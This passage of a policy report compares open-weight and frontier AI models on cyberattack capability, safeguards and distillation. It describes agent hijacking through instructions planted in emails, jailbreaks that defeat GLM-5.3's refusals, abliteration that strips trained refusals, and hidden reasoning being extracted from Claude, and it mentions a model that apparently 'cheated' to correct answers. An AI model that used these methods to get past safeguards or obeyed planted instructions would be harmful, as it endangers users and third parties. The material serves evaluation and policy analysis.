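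The long test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which makes its lag just under seven months. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag must be longer than seven months.

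AISI trusts the network result less. It has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and a stalled run doesn't show what the model lacked. GLM-5.2 may not have had the security skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. If it lost track of the plan, the extra three months would be part of the general lag on long agentic tasks. That matters for forecasting, because a follower that improved at long coding jobs would then improve at network attacks too.

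AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but the cost of those tokens varied widely. At the developers' advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, though repeat attempts don't help at a step the model never gets past.

AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range of four to seven months is shorter, but the earlier one comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how comparable the two are. AISI also warns that the shorter lag doesn't predict whether followers will match the frontier's most recent advance. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing in 2023.

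### Kimi K3 and the last stage of an exploit

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July, was an early test of that question. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. According to CAISI, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points for each vulnerability, with the fewest for reaching the faulty code and the most for executing arbitrary code.

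| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of points | 24% | 32% | |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best US models on both tests. It was close to the frontier on coding at the time, so the weakness was specific to security and may reflect what Moonshot trained it on. Its one complete network attack in ten runs shows that it can do this, but is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack path that its designers built in.

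The joint report doesn't convert these results into months. CAISI had scored GPT-5.5, which came out in April, at 41% on ExploitBench, well above Kimi K3's 32%. Kimi K3 was therefore at least three months behind, give or take a week. This minimum is rough, partly because GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's July report but 24% in the joint test.

### GLM-5.3 narrows the gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after Kimi K3 and held back the weights for two more weeks of safety testing. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains come from post-training. Z.ai writes in the card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled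 environments. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai trained the model mainly to find flaws and its skill at exploiting them emerged as a side effect.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a separate body from Britain's AISI, ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 in October. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The test software had also kept little of the model's reasoning from one turn to the next. After the institute changed three settings, GLM-5.3 submitted something on every task, and its average rose to 8.34.

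| Model | Average points (of 16) | Third of five levels or higher | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 31 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 19 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 5 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

The open-weight record on this test more than doubled in about ten weeks without a new base model. But beating Opus 4.8 doesn't put GLM-5.3 at the frontier, because in CAISI's July tests both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench.

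In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's researchers came to a similar view in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model to April's Mythos Preview and concludes that both are strong at building complete exploits without human help. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%.

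If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, the lag is between four and five months. Anthropic has conflicting interests in that comparison. It sells models that compete with Z.ai's, so it gains nothing commercially by calling a rival's model nearly as good, but the finding supports its case that models with these abilities need strong safeguards.

GLM-5.3 was further behind in other tests. Irregular, an AI security company, ran it through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had already seen this kind of progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GPT-5.2 is more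 than eight months older than GLM-5.3, so the longest lag consistent with Irregular's account is roughly eight months. The lag is shorter if GLM-5.3 matches a later closed model.

Barry, at Epoch AI, estimates a lag of six to seven months from a combined index of cyber benchmarks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox releases tested from September and October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Preparing and testing the Firefox attacks also cost more than $100,000, far more than the attacks themselves. The experiment doesn't measure the lag, because no closed model was run on the same releases, but it does show that a follower can be dangerous without matching the frontier.

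### Finding a flaw, triggering it and taking control

GLM-5.3 can look level with the frontier or well behind it depending on which part of an attack a benchmark scores. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures comparing the model with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| What the benchmark scores | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
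| Progress towards a full exploit (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit-building tasks solved (ExploitGym) | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai's model is slightly ahead at finding flaws but solves only about half as many exploit-building tasks. Z.ai published all three results, including the two less favorable ones.

Some of the success at finding flaws may come from memory. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and reviewed a sample of the successful runs. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the sampled runs. Recalling the original code makes the planted change easier to spot. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the result doesn't show that memory helps followers more. But a high score for finding flaws in well-known software is weak evidence of how well a model would do on unfamiliar software.

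Even within ExploitBench, the average score obscures much of the difference at the top. Triggering a flaw earns a few points, and followers could do that before GLM-5.3. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.2 earned points on 37 of the 41 tasks, but it did not reach the top level on any task in either run.

Two models can both score about 50% on the benchmark even if one achieves arbitrary code execution nearly three times as often as the other. Arbitrary code execution earns all 16 points for a task, and the maximum over the benchmark's 41 tasks is 656. The strongest US models achieved it on 20 tasks on average, which is worth 320 points, or 49% of the maximum, before counting any points from the other 21 tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 52% in the Japanese test but achieved arbitrary code execution on only seven tasks, which supplied a third of its points. The rest came from partial progress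 on other tasks.

The number of attempts also affects the score. The Japanese institute gave each model one attempt per task, while CAISI counted the best of three and measured GLM-5.3 at about 9.8 points instead of 8.34. The best of three is arguably more realistic, since an attacker can usually try again, but it isn't comparable with another model's single-attempt score.

The Japanese institute points out that ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without the other protections of a complete browser. A model that takes control of V8 in this test might therefore still fail to take control of a computer. GLM-5.3's failure against Chrome, which contains V8, is consistent with that, although Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

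### Whether the gap is closing

| Follower | Tester | Test | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, January to September 2025 | AISI | internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI | narrow tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI | simulated network | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | simulated network | just under 7 months |
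| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | combined cyber score | just over 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | CAISI, as AsiaOne reports | cyber assessment | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

No tester in the table has found the lag widening. The rise after the four-month low in the last column comes from a change of tester. CAISI's estimates stayed at about four months from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, and AISI's fell between 2025 and 2026.

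The disagreement about GLM-5.3 comes partly from differences between the tests. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, the stage where GLM-5.3 is weakest. CAISI's combined score for GLM-5.2 also drew on security puzzles and older cyber benchmarks.

The April jump probably explains another part of the difference. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were new in early February, six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release. By late April, four months before the release, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best model scored 100 in February and 150 in April, and a follower arrives in late August. If the follower scores 99, the standard procedure puts it more than six months behind. If it scores 101, the first frontier model at that level dates from April, so the lag drops to about four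 months, even though the follower is still 49 points below the April model. Two careful testers could therefore agree almost exactly on GLM-5.3's ability and still publish lags more than two months apart.

The estimated lag also depends on whether Mythos Preview is counted. Axios reports that, by Z.ai's figures, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench among the models Z.ai tested. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, so the lag on this benchmark could be put at under three months if only public releases count, or at four or five months if Mythos Preview counts too.

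The disagreement greatly affects forecasts of when followers will match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in cyber capability. Followers that were four to seven months behind before that jump, and kept improving at the old rate, would need 11 to 14 months to match it, which would be between March and June 2027. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Z.ai matched it in under five months. If Barry's estimate is right, GLM-5.3 had only reached the level of the models before Mythos Preview, and followers were still roughly on the old schedule.

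Evidence from the last stage of an exploit supports a position between the two. GLM-5.3 takes full control far more often than any earlier follower, but less often than the best US models. Six months is a reasonable estimate for building exploits and running long attacks, and four is better for shorter security tasks. Both estimates rest largely on two models from one company. Kimi K3.1 Pro could change them, because Ament and colleagues note that Moonshot's early results suggest it is stronger than GLM-5.3. However, Moonshot published those results before it released the weights, and the company says it cut the model's hacking skills.

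### Biological capability

There is no comparable measurement of followers' biological capability. When CAISI asked models a private set of sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result reflects the models' safeguards rather than their knowledge.

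CAISI also tested the US models in this part of its study with their developers' filters switched on. In its cyber capability tests, it had the filters turned off to measure the models' full capability. A US model that refuses a biological question may therefore be able to answer it better than a follower model that responds.

General science tests offer only indirect evidence. GLM-5.2 is close behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience, but CAISI reports one score for biology, physics and chemistry combined. A follower could be weaker in biology and make up for it in physics. The small gap suggests that followers aren't far behind on textbook knowledge, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could help someone plan laboratory work or work out why an experiment had failed.

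To measure the lag in biology, a tester would need to give follower models and earlier frontier models the same private, expert-checked tasks, with the filters off, and score whether the answers were right. The lag of four to seven months measured in cyber is not a safe estimate for biology. Followers may take longer to catch up in biology because checking laboratory advice takes an expert or an experiment, while programs can score exploits automatically.

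## Comparing safeguards and safety practice

AISI puts followers' cyber capability four to seven months behind the frontier. A figure like that for safety would be hard to interpret, partly because safety covers three things that can change separately:

- the model's own behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or ignoring malicious instructions hidden in an email
- the protections that a developer runs around the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans
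- the developer's practice, meaning the tests it publishes, its rules for holding a model back and the access it gives to outside evaluators

### Why months don't suit safety

The lag procedure finds the date when the frontier first reached the follower's level. This works for capability because nearly every developer is trying to raise the same scores, and the best score so far can never fall. Refusal scores depend more on each developer's choices. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected results from HELM AIR, a Stanford test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

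| Model | Developer | Weights | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | closed | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, US | closed | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba, China | open | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, US | closed | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, US | open | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai, China | open | 0.55 |
| R1 | DeepSeek, China | open | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | xAI, US | closed | 0.40 |

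Grok-4 came out six months after R1 and scored lower. Alibaba's downloadable model scored higher than Google's closed one. Neither release date nor country predicts these scores well, so a trend line fitted to them would be of little use for forecasting.

Averages can also hide the gap, as they do in mathematics. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists R1 at 0.87 and GPT-5 at 0.98 on HELM Safety, a second Stanford benchmark. That score averages five tests. All six models scored at least 0.92 on four of them, but on the fifth, HarmBench, R1 scored 0.47 and GPT-5 scored 0.98.

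Developers can also become less cautious. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. A follower could therefore close part of the gap in safety practice without changing its own. Comparing each developer's practice on a given date is more informative than measuring a lag in months.

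### How GLM-5.2 behaved in tests

CAISI sent 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, and kept the most effective one for each model. Even with the most effective jailbreak, GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

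The result was different when the prompts stated no malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns on each. Zero refusals in ten tasks is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 30%. Even so, attackers have no reason to announce a malicious purpose, so the exploit tasks are probably the better guide to misuse.

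*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI found a similar contrast. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive biology questions but answered more of them than the US models did. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly reacts to how harmful a request looks, since many dual-use tasks look harmless.

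A higher refusal rate isn't always better, because security teams also build exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a model that refuses all such work is no use to them. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks that advocates of open models overstate this benefit, because attackers change their methods faster than a hospital can change its defences.

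CAISI left the US models' filters on in these tests, but GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would for anyone who downloads it. That is the right comparison for assessing misuse risk, but it doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of filters. Z.ai's own service might also have refused more requests.

### Resistance to hijacking

*Agent hijacking* is an attack on the user. An attacker plants instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of the user's.

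The early results for followers were poor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as frontier US models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

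GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. In HijackEval, CAISI's private test, a model works through invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain planted instructions. CAISI started with 31 public attacks and used a separate set of examples to choose the strongest one for each situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so CAISI calls GLM-5.2 only "potentially more robust" than its Chinese peers.

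These results don't show that followers in general have caught up. R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 come from different companies, and the newer DeepSeek and Moonshot models in CAISI's study still did worse than GLM-5.2. Z.ai may have worked harder on this problem.

### Which protections survive a download

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and ran the tests on both companies' models itself. The Claude result also isn't typical of closed models. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of all-purpose jailbreaks for two others, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI's exploit-building result for GLM-5.2 makes the GLM-5.3 finding easier to believe, though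 it concerns an earlier model.

According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the model that people download.

| Protection | In the downloaded file? | What a malicious user has to do |
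|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | no | nothing |
| Monitoring and account bans | no | nothing |
| Trained refusals | yes | edit or retrain the parameters |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | yes | teach the model the missing skill |

Filters can make a large difference, as they did in Concordia AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but abliteration can remove them, and CAISI didn't test any model with its refusals removed. Its results therefore show how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone, and a determined attacker could do at least that much. Leaving material out of training should be the most lasting safeguard, because the user has to teach the model a missing skill rather than remove a trained behavior. Moonshot did this when it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

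Access rules have the same weakness as filters. In August, Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive security functions for verified users, but Z.ai can enforce this restriction only on its own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

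Anyone who runs an open-weight model can rebuild the protections around it. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running GLM-5.2 must handle access controls, logging and monitoring themselves.

Large cloud companies could handle safety for their customers but may not. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Microsoft's documentation, which says that models Microsoft doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety testing to the customer. Safety tools help a careful company, but an attacker can leave them out.

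### What developers test and publish

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
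| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that includes refusal tests, privacy and incident handling. But Z.ai and Alibaba both got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders. The graders found no published safety framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Such a framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

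Some of the grades may reflect a lack of disclosure as much as poor practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the four lowest-scoring companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey. From the outside, a company that tests its models privately looks much like one that doesn't test them. In the information-sharing category, half of the ten indicators concern voluntary commitments, including a G7 reporting process, an EU code, a public statement on superintelligence and the institute's own survey. Chinese companies have less reason to join some of these. The F grades for risk assessment are harder to explain in these ways.

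The Just Security article argues that US developers test rigorously and publish the results while Chinese developers do neither. That was roughly true of GLM-5.2, for which CAISI found no developer results on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards. The claim is too strong for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai published that model's cyber scores two months later, including the unflattering ones. The *AI Safety Index* also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

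Evaluators are partly responsible for the lack of evidence. According to Just Security, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from Britain's AISI. CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the US government for months.

### Safety work in China outside the developers

Much of China's published safety work comes from laboratories, consultancies and state bodies. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a detailed process. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones according to where people will use a model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. Under the framework, developers should suspend development or deployment of a red-zone model until they have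 reduced the risk. The laboratory placed every model it tested that year in the green or yellow zone.

On paper, this is stricter than the weakened American pledges, but it doesn't bind the companies that build the strongest Chinese models. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was uneven. DeepSeek also did not join a second round of safety commitments.

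Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers around the world for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the latest results showed safeguards against misuse improving and safety on loss of control stagnating.

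Chinese state bodies also test models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that Chinese companies can register for assessments by CAICT, a government research institute. Some findings have been unfavorable to domestic developers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

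### Who wants the safeguard

Followers copy capabilities quickly because customers pay for them. Safety often brings in less money, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) warns that competition may reward profits over safety. Customers notice immediately when a model writes bad code, but they may never find out if it helps someone else hack into a hospital's network.

Regulation can supply the missing incentive, but Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web. DeepSeek's models seem to reflect this. In the September 2025 evaluation, they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Some of that could come from the training data, but the result suggests that developers can shape a model's behaviour when they have a strong reason to.

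The improvements in hijacking resistance fit this explanation. A hijacked agent harms the customer running it, so customers have a reason to prefer a model that resists hijacking. GLM-5.2 did well on tests of hijacking and openly malicious requests, but badly on exploit-building tasks that didn't mention a victim.

Other improvements are harder to explain by commercial interest. Refusing openly malicious requests mainly protects people other than the customer, and GLM-5.2 refuses them far more reliably than R1-0528 did, although CAISI used different requests in the two studies. Moonshot gave up some hacking ability that paying customers might have wanted, and DeepSeek adopted its release policy without any obvious commercial benefit. Concern about reputation and government pressure may explain some of this. Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from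 biology and loss of control. The Just Security article also urges the US to restrict models that fail safety tests, which gives any company hoping to sell there a reason to improve.

Improvements in resistance to hijacking will probably last better than improvements in refusals once the weights are public. People who download a model for their own work want it to resist hijacking, so they have no reason to remove that protection. Those who download it to attack others want to remove the refusals, and better refusal training only makes that slightly more work.

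## Explaining the lag: training on a frontier model's outputs

A follower can pick up skills from a frontier model by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. It doesn't get the filters around the frontier model, which run on the developer's servers. American officials often present distillation as the main reason that Chinese followers stay so close to the frontier. If they are right, distillation should also explain some of the differences between domains, because a follower can copy only what the stronger model outputs.

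### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook form of distillation, a weaker model (the *student*) learns to match all of the stronger model's (the *teacher's*) probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *q*(*v*) and the student gives it *p*(*v*), training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

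−Σ<sub>v</sub> *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 6% and "purple" almost none. From this one example, the student learns the right answer and that "Sydney" is a much more plausible mistake than "purple".

Outsiders copying a closed model usually get only its text, which contains the word Canberra but not the 6%. Over many samples, each token appears about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply, so training on text moves the student toward the same probabilities but needs more data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the word "distillation" inaccurate for this text-only version, though people in the policy debate use it for both.

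A developer copying a closed model goes through roughly four steps:

1. Collect or write a large number of tasks in the domain it wants to improve, and send them to the stronger model.
2. Throw out the bad answers. A program can do this where the answer is checkable, and a model can grade the rest.
3. Train its own model to reproduce the answers that remain.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning on its model's own attempts.

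The fourth step matters because a strong teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes, so its transcripts rarely show how to recover from them. Alibaba's Qwen team measured the effect of this step with its own models in 2025. A small model trained on a larger one's finished answers scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. When the small model wrote its own attempts and the larger one graded them, the score rose to 74.4%, using a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed. This method is easiest for a developer that holds the teacher's weights, although Microsoft researchers have shown a version that works from the teacher's text alone.

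Frontier developers also hide the reasoning before the answer, which is the part of the output that would teach a student model most. OpenAI doesn't show it by default, and Claude now returns a summary. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Anyone training on these outputs then gets the answer to a hard problem without the method. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, Lambert considers the full reasoning, together with the model's tool calls, perfect material for the third step.

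Hiding a model's reasoning protects it only partly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several Chinese developers recovering some of Claude's hidden reasoning. One sent more than 12,000 test requests to find a method, and most failed. A developer can also do without the hidden reasoning when a program can check its model's answers, as DeepSeek showed with R1. Hiding reasoning should therefore slow followers most on work that a program can't check.

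### What survives in a smaller copy

The best-documented copies come from DeepSeek itself, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI collected the scores.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen copy | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
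| Qwen copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Between the largest and the smallest copy, the score falls by 10 points on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and by 28 points on GPQA's science questions. GPQA questions have four options, so the smallest copy scores only 9 points better than guessing. The drop may be larger on GPQA partly because scientific knowledge takes more room in a small model's parameters than mathematical method does.

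But MATH is also the easiest test in the table. The copies' error rate on MATH nearly triples, from 5.7% to 16.1%, and their score on the harder AIME problems drops by 44 points. Difficulty seems to matter at least as much as subject. The size limit also matters less for the flagship followers, because a model such as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has plenty of capacity for what it copies.

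To explain a lag, it is more useful to ask how much compute distillation saves. On GPQA, distilled models matched models that had used several times as much pre-training compute, and on MATH they matched models that had used at least a hundred times as much. Epoch AI distrusts these savings because they vary so much between benchmarks, so it looks at broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of how it was trained. People preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

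Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the saving were fivefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have the equivalent of half. A developer that cares about only a few narrow skills could save much more.

Distillation requires relatively little data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

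### What Anthropic and the US government allege

The MiniMax figure comes from an accusation by Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

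None of the three companies had officially answered when Open published *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions*. Anthropic isn't neutral, because it competes with all three and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it uses the findings to argue that the followers' progress doesn't show those limits have failed. But other American developers made similar complaints that month. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries.

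The White House took up the accusation in April and made it specific in July. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 and had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). CyberScoop points out that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also objected to the lack of evidence.

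The Chinese replies focused on timing. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, said Fable was released on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval, in a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry called the charges baseless and said that many American companies also distil Chinese models.

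The timing argument doesn't rule out distillation. By scaling01's count, K3 appeared 37 days after Fable 5. That is too short a time to pre-train a model of K3's size, so Fable 5 almost certainly didn't influence K3's base model. But developers add distilled data during post-training, the last stage of training, and a month is long enough to add some.

Anthropic's September evidence suggests that Moonshot trained on Opus, an older and weaker line of models than Fable. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. It reports that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, showed them Claude's answers and saved part of the exchanges for training. Nearly all of that relayed traffic went to Opus. So Moonshot probably did train on Claude's outputs, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it trained on Fable's. Kratsios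 may have had other information.

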